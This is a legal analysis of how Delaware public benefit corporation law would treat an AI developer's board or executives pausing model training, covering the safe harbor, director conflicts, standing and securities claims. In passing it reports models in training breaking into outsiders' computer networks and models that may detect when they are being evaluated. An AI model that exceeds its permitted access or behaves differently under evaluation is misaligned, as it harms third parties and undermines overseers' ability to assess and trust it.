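To assess the danger, the board would want test results from existing models, an account of past incidents and the opinion of outside evaluators. It should also hear from employees who think the company is overreacting. A plaintiff would ask why the board didn't move more computing power to safety work and let training continue. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety work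 in a sample week in July, so a board in its position would have room to shift more. The minutes should explain why the directors thought a cheaper measure would fall short, and what the staff would do with the six months.

Directors have less evidence when deciding whether to halt before training than before release, because staff can test a finished model but can only predict what a planned one will do from its predecessors. But Anthropic told investors that models may detect when someone is evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety." It added that unexpected abilities sometimes appear in training and may go unnoticed until after release. The directors could not prove that the next model would be dangerous, and section 365(b) does not require them to. They would need to understand what the tests showed and how far to trust them.

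The board would need its finance staff to forecast the revenue the company would lose, the bills that would continue and the chance of a default. Directors who halted training without checking the company's loan terms would give a plaintiff an easy argument, because they could have checked them in an afternoon.

A pause would hurt some of the people materially affected. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and some of them may have planned their own products around the next model. Patients could also lose from a delay, since the company told investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The directors don't have to quantify these losses, but they should discuss them. Morrison Foerster's reading of *Drakes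 Landing* suggests that studying just one of the three interests might be enough, but a board would be rash to rely on that.

Few directors can judge a model's safety for themselves. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and experts, so they may accept the safety team's analysis if they have no reason to distrust it. Their reliance would be harder to defend if the entire analysis came from one executive who had already decided on the outcome.

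### Stock, rivals and missions

A director is generally not disinterested if a decision would give her a material benefit that the stockholders as a whole will not share. Owning company stock rarely creates such a conflict in a decision to pause, because a director who owns it loses money along with the other stockholders.

Stock in a competitor is more dangerous. Suppose a director holds $200 million of shares in a rival developer, most of her wealth. A six-month halt sends customers to that rival, so she profits from a decision that hurts the stockholders she is supposed to serve. Section 365(b) would almost certainly not protect her vote. A few thousand dollars of the same stock in a retirement fund would not matter, because it is too little to influence her. A director who is a senior executive at a cloud provider would be harder to classify. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned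 investors that its major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. Those providers also sell it computing power, and thezvi reports that Google and Amazon hold its stock. A pause might hurt the executive's employer as a supplier and stockholder but help it as a competitor, so he would do best to stay out of the vote.

A director who also sits on the board of an AI safety charity gains no money from a pause. Her concern for safety cannot be a conflict in itself, since the company's own charter names a public benefit that she must weigh. If it were, any director who took the charter seriously would lose the protection of section 365(b). The problem is her formal duty to the charity, because Delaware courts expect someone who serves two organizations to be loyal to both. If the charity's rules require her to put safety first, she may be unable to balance it against profit. A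 plaintiff could make this argument about directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards. It seems weak if the charity merely has a similar mission, and stronger if the charity has campaigned for the pause in question. A director who is elected by a mission-minded body but does not sit on it is in a safer position, since every director owes the seat to someone.

If four of the seven directors held large stakes in the rival, section 365(b) would not protect them. The other three could probably still claim its protection, because the section refers to "such director's decision." The four would also lose the benefit of section 365(c), and since exculpation does not cover disloyalty, they might have to pay damages. A judge would probably make them prove that the pause was entirely fair to the company, a test that is awkward to apply to a decision with no price and no counterparty. The suit would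 very likely survive a motion to dismiss, which would give the company good reason to settle.

If a board has too few disinterested directors, Greco and Guarnera advise it to consider giving the decision to a committee of the disinterested directors it does have. If the three directors without stakes in the rival formed such a committee and chose the pause, the motives of the other four would matter much less.

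### What kind of pause would be waste

After *Drakes Landing*, a plaintiff who relies on the last condition of section 365(b) would probably have to show that the company got essentially nothing for what it gave up. In the example, the company gets six months of safety work and a lower chance of an expensive accident. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth $27 billion, which is enough to defeat a claim of waste. The company's finances also help the directors, because a cost it can pay out of cash looks less reckless than one that might ruin it.

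A pause would be wasteful only in very unusual circumstances. The board might halt training over a flaw that engineers had already fixed, even though everyone agreed that no danger remained. It might delete the only copies of its models when locking them away would have protected the public just as well. Or it might knowingly default on its loans, so that creditors could seize the models and sell them to the least careful bidder. In most such cases, a plaintiff would find it easier to show that the directors were uninformed than to prove waste.

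A documented, time-limited halt by directors without conflicts should survive a suit, most likely because the court would grant a motion to dismiss. This should hold even if the company has publicly admitted that stockholders would lose money. The law does not require a time limit, but setting one caps the cost and brings the question back to the board while the evidence is fresh. A court would probably reach the same result if the directors held back a finished model. The stockholders' complaint would be more concrete because the company would already have paid for the training, but the directors would also have better evidence about what the model could do.

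### When the chief executive gives the order

Executives usually order a halt before a board can meet. Suppose the chief executive learns at midnight that a model in training has broken into another company's network. He stops the run and tells the directors only that the schedule has slipped. They never discuss it, and six months later the run is still on hold.

He could easily defend stopping the model on the first night, since somebody has to deal with emergencies between board meetings. Few judges would call it grossly negligent to stop a model that was attacking other people's computers. Postponing the company's main product for half a year would be harder to defend, because one would expect the board to make that decision. The PBC safe harbor covers directors' decisions, and no director made this one. A chief executive who also sits on the board could argue that he acted as a director,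 but a director normally has no power to run the company alone.

The other directors would have no decision to defend either. The business judgment rule can protect a considered choice to do nothing, but it does not protect inattention. Stockholders would still find it harder to win damages from these directors than from the chief executive, because a claim that directors neglected their oversight requires proof of bad faith, which is hard to show.

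According to the insurance broker Gallagher, the Delaware Supreme Court made clear in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Officers have less protection from damages, however. Until August 1, 2022, a charter could exculpate only directors. It can now also exculpate certain officers, but not in a suit brought by the corporation or on its behalf. Cal Corporate Law's *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?* points out that this limit does not apply to directors. A suit over revenue lost in a pause would ordinarily be derivative, meaning brought on the corporation's behalf, so the clause would not help the chief executive in the case he is most likely to face.

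Many of the people who might stop a training run cannot get even this limited protection. JD Supra's *Delaware Extends Exculpation Rights to Senior Officers* lists the eligible officers, including the president, the chief executive, the chief financial and legal officers, and others named as executives in the company's securities filings. According to the law firm Mintz (2022), no other officer or employee qualifies, and the protection exists only if the company adopts a charter provision. A head of safety or a research manager could easily fall outside the list.

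It is also unclear whether officers may weigh the public's interests on their own authority. Section 365(a) applies to the board, but section 362(a) of the Delaware Code provides that a PBC "shall be managed in a manner that balances" the same three interests, without specifying who manages it. An officer could reasonably argue that he may therefore weigh them too. He could add that the part of section 365(c) that keeps a failure to balance from counting as bad faith or disloyalty does not mention directors. These arguments might help him show that he was loyal, but they would not bring him within section 365(b). He would have to rely on the ordinary business judgment rule, whose application to officers is less settled.

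The company can fix most of this with little effort. If the board meets within a few days, hears the evidence and votes to continue the halt, section 365(b) can protect the directors' decision from then on. Better still, the board could pass a resolution in advance that lets named executives stop a run for 72 hours and requires a board meeting before the time is up. An executive who used that power would be carrying out the board's instructions.

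### Pausing alone

The directors would have more trouble defending an indefinite halt that they expect to make nobody safer. For example, the board might stop all training until the whole industry can develop AI safely, even though its minutes record a unanimous belief that competitors will carry on and release equivalent models within months.

Anthropic has often expressed doubts about pausing alone. Fortune (2026) recalls that when the company dropped its earlier pause commitment in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development across the industry. According to Gizmodo, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner." A Fudan University summary says the company's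 report said a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the industry. The newsletter also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop," meaning AI that improves itself.

Statements like these would be useful to a plaintiff. He would argue that if competitors will release the same capabilities anyway, the halt does nothing for the public or anyone else the technology affects, so the directors had nothing to balance against the stockholders' loss. He could call that waste almost by definition. A halt without an end date would also leave a company with $895 billion of computing commitments selling aging models to pay for them. He might even argue that the public ends up worse off when a careful developer drops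 out and less careful ones take the lead. Stopping also would not protect the company from its rivals' mistakes. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

The directors could answer that a halt that accomplishes "much less" still accomplishes something. Their own model could do damage in addition to whatever a competitor's model does, and the company would be liable for some of that additional damage. A leading developer that gave up billions of dollars might also persuade governments or rivals to act. Nobody can predict that with confidence, but courts rarely second-guess directors' predictions.

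The directors might also say that they refuse to build something dangerous even if others will. Many people of ordinary, sound judgment think that way. But a public benefit has to be an effect on others, and a refusal that changes nothing for anyone has no such effect. A charter like Anthropic's, which commits the company to "responsibly develop" AI, supports this argument better because "responsibly" describes how the company behaves as well as what it achieves.

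The objection to pausing unilaterally applies mainly to halts meant to slow AI progress as a whole, and has little force against a company that stops to repair its own controls. When Anthropic paused some of its training after its models had gained access to outsiders' computers, the danger came from its own systems, so stopping would have reduced the danger whatever competitors did.

A board that ordered an indefinite halt would probably still win if it recorded one of these reasons in its minutes and the directors believed it. But a claim of waste would be more likely to survive a motion to dismiss here than in the other cases considered, because the directors' records would suggest that the company got nothing. The directors could reduce that risk by setting a review date, stating what would let training restart, and recording any benefit they honestly thought possible, even if unlikely.

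### Permission without obligation

The same deference protects a board that decides to carry on. Suppose the directors in the example study the same evidence, discuss it just as carefully and vote to start the training run on schedule. Section 365(b) protects them because they are informed, they have no conflict, and the company will get a new model to sell. Section 365(c) matters more here than in a pause case, because a director with a large holding might make hundreds of millions of dollars from a successful release. Under that section, owning the stock would not by itself give her a conflict.

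Wachtell Lipton wrote after *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The statute requires directors to weigh these interests but leaves the result to them. Before the decision, the investment firm Variant had argued in *AI Governance* that Delaware only checks whether a board considered the public benefit, and that "going through the motions is enough." The essay added that no court had held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first state adopted such a law. This is limited evidence, because hardly anyone has asked a court to do so. Variant found that stockholders had sued only four of the publicly traded Delaware PBCs, and that none of the suits concerned the duty to balance. Still, *Drakes Landing* gave no reason to expect stricter review.

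Someone could still argue that balancing sometimes requires a pause. A board that favored the stockholders every time, however large the harm to others, would arguably be ranking the interests instead of balancing them. A long series of such decisions might support that claim, but a single decision almost certainly would not, because the statute assigns no weights to the interests and a judge who ordered a halt would have to supply them.

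The safe harbor's last condition supports a better argument. Suppose evaluators tell the board that a model will probably help someone kill thousands of people, and the directors believe them but release it anyway for the revenue. No person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision, so on a plain reading the directors lose the protection of section 365(b). But if the phrase means only waste, they might keep it, because the company is being paid for the model. In *Drakes Landing* nobody claimed that the company had profited by hurting outsiders, so a later judge might refuse to extend the waste reading to a case where it had. The statute's broader wording would then apply, and the directors would lose protection. Even so, this argument requires directors to believe that a catastrophe is likely, and such a board would usually have plenty of other legal reasons to stop, including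 the company's own liability.

A stockholder might instead claim that a board cannot be informed about models it has no time to test. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But directors need only the information reasonably available, so a board may proceed or pause on incomplete evidence. A board that never asked for safety tests would be much harder to defend. Even then, a judge would be more likely to tell the directors to consider the question properly than to order a halt, and they could continue after doing so.

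Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years describing its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and how well it has met them. Those standards could include the test results at which the board would stop training. Missing its own standard would embarrass the company and give a plaintiff useful evidence, but the board chooses the standards and can change them.

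Founders who wanted to require a pause would have to put a specific condition in the charter. Variant suggests a promise to deploy the most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation, a condition that a court could check against the facts. Anthropic's stated purpose contains no such condition. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company also told investors it could not assure them it would achieve that purpose.

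## Who has standing to enforce the balancing duty

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law determines which stockholders may sue a PBC's directors to enforce the balancing duty. It requires the plaintiffs to own, "individually or collectively," at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company has shares listed on a national securities exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. The same rule applies whether stockholders object to the board's decision to pause AI development or to its failure to do so.

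Because 2% of $100 million is $2 million, the 2% threshold applies only to listed companies worth less than $100 million. For larger listed companies, the threshold is $2 million.

### What it costs to qualify

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. The $2 million of stock needed to sue was about 24,100 shares, so a thousand people with 25 shares each could sue together. If Anthropic had stayed private at the same value, they would have needed about $22 billion of stock, or 11,000 times as much.

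The listing lowered the ownership threshold for suing to enforce the balancing duty, which made suits by small holders possible. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering, enough for some 40,000 separate groups of plaintiffs to meet the threshold. Amazon and Google did not need the lower threshold, because each holds stock worth more than $100 billion, or about 9% of the company.

Only outstanding shares count toward the 2%. Anthropic's value rises to about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example when employees exercise options. An employee can't use unexercised options to reach either threshold.

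The $2 million test depends on the market price on the filing date, so a pause that lowers the share price also raises the number of shares plaintiffs need. If the price fell 10% from $83, they would need about 26,800 shares. The increase would matter little to an investment fund, but it could disqualify a group of small investors who had only just enough shares.

Stockholders who cannot sell their shares may have more reason to sue. Most people who owned Anthropic stock before the listing agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders agreed not to sell for up to 365 days, with some exceptions. If the board announced a long pause in AI development during that time, an investor who objected might be unable to sell, leaving a lawsuit as one of the few options.

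OpenAI Group PBC has no listed shares, so stockholders must hold the full 2% of its stock to sue. That is about $17 billion of stock at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and it would be $28 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and that of employees and other investors at 47%, which leaves about 26% for the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft and the foundation could each sue alone. Microsoft seems more likely to sue over a pause, because the foundation can replace the directors instead.

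Some of the biggest outside investors may also own 2%, but hardly any employee could. To reach 2%, a researcher with $20 million of OpenAI stock would need to join with about 850 colleagues who each held as much. She could sue on her own if OpenAI listed its shares.

A company can also change who qualifies by issuing new shares. Under MPower's rescue financing, a stockholder with 9% before the lenders converted their debt would have had about 1.8% afterwards, too little to bring a balancing claim against a private company. A private AI developer that ran out of cash during a long halt might need a similar rescue, and stockholders who waited to sue could fall below the threshold.

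### What the 2020 amendment changed

The two figures date from 2013. When the legislature revised the PBC law in 2020, it kept them but changed the kinds of lawsuit they govern. Under the earlier text, which appears in Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019), stockholders with enough shares "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce section 365(a) on the corporation's behalf. That text did not expressly forbid anyone else from suing. It also did not mention direct suits, so someone with ten shares could have argued that a direct suit required no minimum stake.

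The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* changed the provision from a permission to a prohibition, so plaintiffs below the threshold may no longer bring "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement. The official synopsis, reproduced in Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), describes this as a clarification, as does the law firm Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*. The amendment may have done more than clarify, since the old text arguably left direct suits open to everyone.

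The amendment also added a sentence that keeps the other conditions for derivative suits in place. One of these, section 327, generally requires a plaintiff to have owned stock when the board made the decision he is challenging. An investor who buys Anthropic shares after hearing about a pause usually could not bring a derivative suit over it.

### Which claims need the minimum stake

Section 367 covers actions "to enforce the balancing requirement," so it should not apply to every claim against a PBC's directors. If a director votes for a pause while holding $200 million of stock in a rival, a stockholder could accuse her of breaching the duty of loyalty, which directors of every corporation owe. He could probably bring that claim with a single share. A single share should also be enough for a stockholder who claims that the company interfered with his right to vote.

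Claims of carelessness are harder to classify. Suppose ten OpenAI employees who own a little stock allege that the board halted training without asking what the halt would cost. They would call this a breach of the duty of care, a claim that requires no minimum stake. The directors would answer that the employees are really challenging how the board treated the stockholders' interests, which would make it a balancing claim subject to the minimum.

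No court appears to have settled whether section 367 covers claims that directors breached their duty of care. The words "any other type of action" suggest that the legislature wanted to stop plaintiffs from avoiding the threshold by changing the form of their suit, but directors would owe a duty of care even without section 365(a). The result probably depends on what the complaint attacks. If the employees say that the board gave too little weight to their financial interests, they are asking the court to enforce the balancing duty. If they say that the directors voted without reading anything, they have a decent argument that section 367 does not apply.

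*Drakes Landing* makes this choice awkward for small stockholders. Cook expected a complaint, at least under enhanced scrutiny, to address all three interests. Such a complaint looks very much like an attempt to enforce the balancing requirement, so the directors can object that the plaintiffs own too little stock. If the plaintiffs leave balancing out, their complaint may get past section 367 but then fail under the PBC safe harbor, which covers any decision "implicating" the balance requirement. The MPower plaintiffs easily met the ownership threshold but lost because of the safe harbor.

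The distinction matters much more at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where plaintiffs can reach the $2 million threshold easily enough that few would argue about the distinction.

### People outside the company

Section 365(b) gives members of the public, including users, no claim over balancing, even when the charter names humanity as the beneficiary. Users may have contract or consumer-law claims if a model harms them, but these claims do not depend on the PBC form. Employees have no additional rights as employees, however much they know about the danger, though those who own shares may pool them with other stockholders' to sue.

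A rival laboratory has no standing to sue as a competitor, but it could gain standing as a stockholder by buying shares. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, both develop their own models, and both bought shares in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's offering. A competitor would have little reason to sue to end a pause, since it would normally benefit from one. If it sued to force a pause, a judge might well doubt that it could fairly represent the other stockholders.

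A charity that campaigns for AI safety could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and would then have standing to claim that a later decision to release a model ignored the public's interests. It would probably lose, because section 365(b) requires so much deference to directors. To get standing at OpenAI, it would need to invest more than 8,000 times as much.

Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI show the use and limits of section 367. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. New York University's Grunin Center, in *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), notes that he had no equity in OpenAI and suggests that the ownership requirement could help protect the company from people like him. That requirement would stop him from suing over balancing, but section 367 does not restrict claims like those in his second complaint, filed in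 August 2024. It made 15 claims, including fraud and breach of contract, and relied on promises he said OpenAI's founders had made to him.

### The Trust's single share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, almost certainly could not bring a balancing suit alone. Section 367's 2% test is based on the number of shares held, regardless of their votes. The Trust holds one share of Class T stock, with no economic rights, while a valuation of $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13 billion shares. This conclusion is an inference from the section's wording, since no court seems to have applied it to a share like the Trust's.

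The $2 million test is slightly less clear, but a court would probably find that Class T stock does not meet it. The statute refers to "market value," and the stock does not trade on a market, has no buyers, and carries no claim on the company's profits. The trustees could argue that a buyer would pay far more than $2 million for the right to choose most of the board of a trillion-dollar company.

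The co-founders' company has the same problem, because its votes also come from a single share. The founders could rely on any ordinary stock they own themselves. The Trust could join other stockholders whose combined holdings meet the threshold. It would seldom need to, because it can replace directors who neglect the public benefit.

### The attorney general

The state attorney general protects the public's interest in an ordinary charity because the charity has no owners to do it. Latsonas argues that attorneys general have a similar role over public benefit corporations, and that Delaware's could in principle sue if OpenAI departed from its duty to humanity. He traces this power to an old English rule under which the Crown oversaw the public interest, but he does not cite a Delaware statute that extends it to public benefit corporations.

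The PBC subchapter does not mention the attorney general. Read literally, section 367 prevents the attorney general from suing to enforce the balancing duty, because it bars "any action" to do so unless the plaintiffs own enough stock. A court might hesitate to apply this limit to the state, but the attorney general would still need a legal basis for suing. Some of the confusion about the attorney general's role may come from the name "public benefit corporation", which California uses for a type of nonprofit that its attorney general does supervise.

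Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse or misuse of corporate powers. This applies to PBCs too, since they are subject to the rest of the corporation law. But dissolving Anthropic because its board weighed a risk badly would be far too drastic, and a judge seems very unlikely to agree to it.

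Because a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California have much more influence over it than the PBC form alone would give them over Anthropic. That influence comes from charity law and from the agreements they reached during OpenAI's restructuring.

### Whether the public benefit is enforceable

Critics of the PBC form argue that a promise to the public means little if only investors can enforce it. Latsonas doubts that a duty to something as broad as humanity can bind anyone, and he expects companies to benefit from the form's good reputation while still putting stockholders first. He also interviewed Greg Curtis, who runs Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit that owns stock in Patagonia. The clothing company is one of the best-known benefit corporations, but Curtis worries that the form can slide into "greenwashing completely." He thinks it lets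 directors avoid real scrutiny by citing several competing aims.

The financial incentives support the critics. In the six-month halt example, a stockholder who sued over the pause could claim it cost the company billions of dollars. If the board had refused to pause and the new model had made money, a stockholder who sued on the public's behalf would have no loss to recover. He could ask a judge to order the directors to reconsider, but lawyers who are paid out of damages would have little reason to take his case. Section 367 applies equally to both plaintiffs, but the one who objects to the pause is much more likely to sue.

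Some critics feared that PBCs would weaken the legal standards for ordinary corporations, an argument that Brett McDonnell examined in a 2021 article on the "corrosion critique." The Grunin Center thinks that remarks in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* support this concern, because the court pointed to other legal forms that Meta could have chosen if it had wanted its directors to consider wider interests. If the critics are right about both this effect and the weak enforcement of PBC duties, directors of ordinary corporations can leave the public interest to PBCs, whose own directors can neglect it with little fear of a lawsuit.

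Defenders of the form reply that lawsuits are only one source of pressure. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, an article by the law firm Farrell Fritz about xAI's use of a similar form, lists several others. A benefit corporation that misses its stated goals can damage its reputation with customers, regulators and the skilled people it wants to hire. Activist investors may also see less point in replacing the board, since new directors would have the same duty to weigh the public benefit.

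Elections are probably the best of these replies for the two AI companies. At most PBCs, the investors who elect the board also profit when it neglects the public. But Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's foundation have a mission to protect, and each can change the board without proving anything in court. The strength of this reply depends on the people who run those bodies, however, and an outsider cannot use section 367 to make them act.

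Disclosure is a weaker check on directors in Delaware than elsewhere. Farrell Fritz writes that benefit corporations must report publicly on their performance, but the statement that Delaware requires goes only to stockholders. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) notes that many other states require public annual reports, outside evaluations or a director with special responsibility for the benefit. A Delaware company can require public statements and outside certification in its charter or bylaws. Anthropic's statement will be public in practice because it goes to too many stockholders to stay private. OpenAI's statement might stay private because the company has far fewer stockholders.

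Reputation restrains directors only when outsiders find out what happened. The break-ins that led to the pauses of 2026 became widely known. But if a board approved a risky training run on thin evidence and no visible accident followed, its reputation would not suffer. Public opinion may also favor a release, particularly among customers who have been waiting for the model.

### How often stockholders have used it

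Nobody seems to have brought a successful suit to enforce the balancing duty, and there is little sign that anyone has tried. The Grunin Center's 2025 report identified no derivative suits over a company's public benefit obligations. The decision in *Drakes Landing* came later, but that case was mainly a dispute about price. Almost a month after the decision, Latsonas wrote of an "absence of case-law", which was out of date, but he was right that no Delaware court had explained what a proper balance requires.

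The lack of suits has several possible explanations. The 2% threshold prevents most stockholders of private companies from suing, and until recently few PBCs were listed. Lawyers may also have read section 365(b) and concluded that they would lose. Some boards may have balanced the interests well enough that nobody wanted to sue. The threshold is no longer much of an obstacle at Anthropic. If its board makes an expensive safety decision and nobody sues, the protection in section 365(b) will be a more likely reason than a shortage of eligible plaintiffs.

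## What a shareholder suit over a pause would look like

Suppose an investment fund owns enough Anthropic stock to meet the ownership threshold and objects to a six-month halt in training. Its lawyers would probably write to the company before suing. Cook criticized the MPower stockholders for skipping this step, and Cooley tells PBC boards to expect such letters from experienced investors.

### Asking for the board's papers

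A stockholder who asks for books and records under section 220 needs a proper purpose, one reasonably related to the stockholder's own interests. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if there is a "credible basis" for suspecting it, but disagreeing with the board is not enough. If an ordinary corporation announced a halt that would cost stockholders money even in the long run, the announcement might supply that basis. At a PBC it probably would not, because the PBC statute allows directors to make that choice. The stockholder would need further evidence, such as a news report that a director owns a large stake in a rival.

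Section 220 sets no minimum shareholding for requesting company documents, and such a request is not a suit to enforce the balancing duty. A researcher with a few OpenAI shares could therefore probably use Section 220 to find out why the board had or had not stopped a training run.

She could obtain fewer company records than she once could have. Cooley's *Delaware amends Section 220* (2025) describes how courts had gradually given stockholders access to emails and texts, some many years old. On March 25, 2025, Delaware narrowed the section to a fixed list of formal records. According to JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*, the list includes board and committee minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. The statute's text on Counsel Stack also lists the charter, the bylaws and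 three years of communications to stockholders generally. A stockholder must describe the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must specifically relate to the stated purpose.

After a pause, the fund could expect to get the test results and cost forecasts that the directors saw, and perhaps a questionnaire that mentions the rival's stock. It probably would not get messages in which executives argued about the decision. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that stockholders can sometimes obtain further records, but they must show a compelling need for specific documents. If a board kept no minutes, a judge may order the company to hand over the nearest equivalent, which could mean emails. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) concludes that companies with thorough and consistent board records are best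 placed to use the new limits.

### Asking the board to sue itself

Revenue lost in a pause is the company's loss, so the board normally decides whether to sue over it. Before a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, they must ask the directors to bring the case or explain in detail why asking would be futile. Most plaintiffs argue futility because asking is usually a mistake. A shareholder who asks concedes that the board can consider the request impartially, and the business judgment rule then protects a refusal.

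The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A judge asks whether each director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability. Asking the board to sue is futile only if the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors in office when the suit begins.

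Anthropic has seven directors, so the fund would have to disqualify four. It could start with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, if it had evidence that he profited from the halt. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is also a director, and a judge would be unlikely to consider her independent of him. The fund would still need two more. The Standard names Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as lead independent director, and lists Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fund could argue that directors elected by the Trust will do what the Trust wants, but Delaware courts require further evidence before they treat a director as dependent on whoever elected her.

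The fund would also have difficulty claiming that the directors fear liability. If the charter has an exculpation clause, they face no substantial likelihood of paying damages for carelessness, so the fund would have to allege facts suggesting that at least half the board acted disloyally or in bad faith.

A suit against an informed, independent board would therefore probably fail on a motion to dismiss, possibly before the judge reached the question of balancing. If the judge did reach it, the PBC safe harbor would give the directors a second ground for dismissal. The fund could try to avoid the demand rule by suing directly, arguing that section 365(a) protects the stockholders' own financial interests. But a fall in the share price caused by lost revenue is ordinarily a derivative injury, and the PBC safe harbor applies to direct suits too.

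### What a judge could order

A suit could get past this stage if, for example, four directors held large stakes in a rival. The company could then appoint a committee of independent directors to take over the case and ask the court to end it. If that failed, the fund would be entitled to discovery, including the emails that stockholders now largely cannot get under section 220 before they sue.

The halt would probably be over before a court ruled. The MPower stockholders sued in August 2025 and lost in July 2026, even without discovery or a trial. A fund suing over a pause could ask for a faster hearing and an order to restart training, but it would have to show harm that money could not repair, which would be hard because its complaint is about money. A judge would also be reluctant to supervise an engineering project, especially one that the directors consider dangerous. It seems more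 realistic that the judge would order disinterested directors to make the decision again, and they might choose the same pause.

Damages are unlikely even if the suit survives, because exculpation and section 365(c) usually protect directors who have no conflict of interest. If a director does have a conflict, the fund would still have to prove how much the company lost. That would mean estimating what a model the company never trained would have earned against competitors' models that may not exist yet.

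A judgment would also be hard to collect. No ordinary director could pay the $27 billion in the earlier example. Under section 145, a company may cover directors' legal expenses in a derivative suit but generally not the judgment, since it would be paying damages to itself. Insurance might cover a small part of the judgment. The parties would be more likely to settle for an insurance payment and a change in procedure, such as regular board review of any long halt.

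### Misleading investors

Investors who say the company misled them when they bought its stock can sue under federal law, and the directors' balancing duty under PBC law is no defense. Because these investors sue for their own losses, they don't have to ask the board to act first or meet the ownership threshold in section 367.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers recover if a company's registration statement, the document it files before selling stock to the public, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. The registration statement includes the prospectus. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company is liable even if it was careful, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. Buyers must trace their shares to the offering,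 which should be easier in the first months after Anthropic's listing, when most earlier holders have agreed not to sell.

Section 11 damages depend on how far a share has fallen below the price the buyer paid, with that price capped at the offering price. If Anthropic's stock fell 10% below $83, the loss on the 980 million shares it sold would be about $8 billion. The company would owe nothing for any part of the fall it could show had another cause.

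Investors who sued over the prospectus after a pause would have to show that something was wrong with it when it took effect, and a later pause does not make it false. They would also struggle to argue that they had not been told of the risk. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the balancing duty, and the prospectus warns that serving the mission may mean lost opportunities and may conflict even with stockholders' long-term interests. According to NDTV Profit, the company also told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports a further warning that voting stockholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

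The newsletter thezvi argues that Anthropic's prospectus is "downplaying" both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A plaintiff could use that criticism to argue that the document made an expensive halt sound less likely than it was. The plaintiff would need supporting facts, such as an internal plan to stop training at a capability level that the company expected to reach within months.

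Specific warnings protect a company best. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an optimistic forecast may not be misleading if meaningful warnings accompany it. The length of those warnings matters little, and long lists are routine. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks before going public. Congress added a statutory protection for forecasts in 1995, but it excludes initial public offerings, so it could help Anthropic only with statements made after its offering.

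A warning that something "may" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook because the company had described the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic would have had a similar problem if its board had voted on November 10 to halt training in January and its prospectus had still said only that it might delay a model. The August pause is less likely to create this problem because Anthropic had announced the halt and the break-ins before it filed the prospectus publicly.

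Late changes to a prospectus matter because section 11 applies to the version in force when the registration takes effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's amended filing contained new text on AI safety. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that a table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing. The November 2 amendment filled in the $895.4 billion total and separately estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in potential payments without fixed commitments. Those figures help investors judge what a pause would cost. If the table had stayed blank, investors could have argued more strongly that the company hid how badly a long halt could hurt it.

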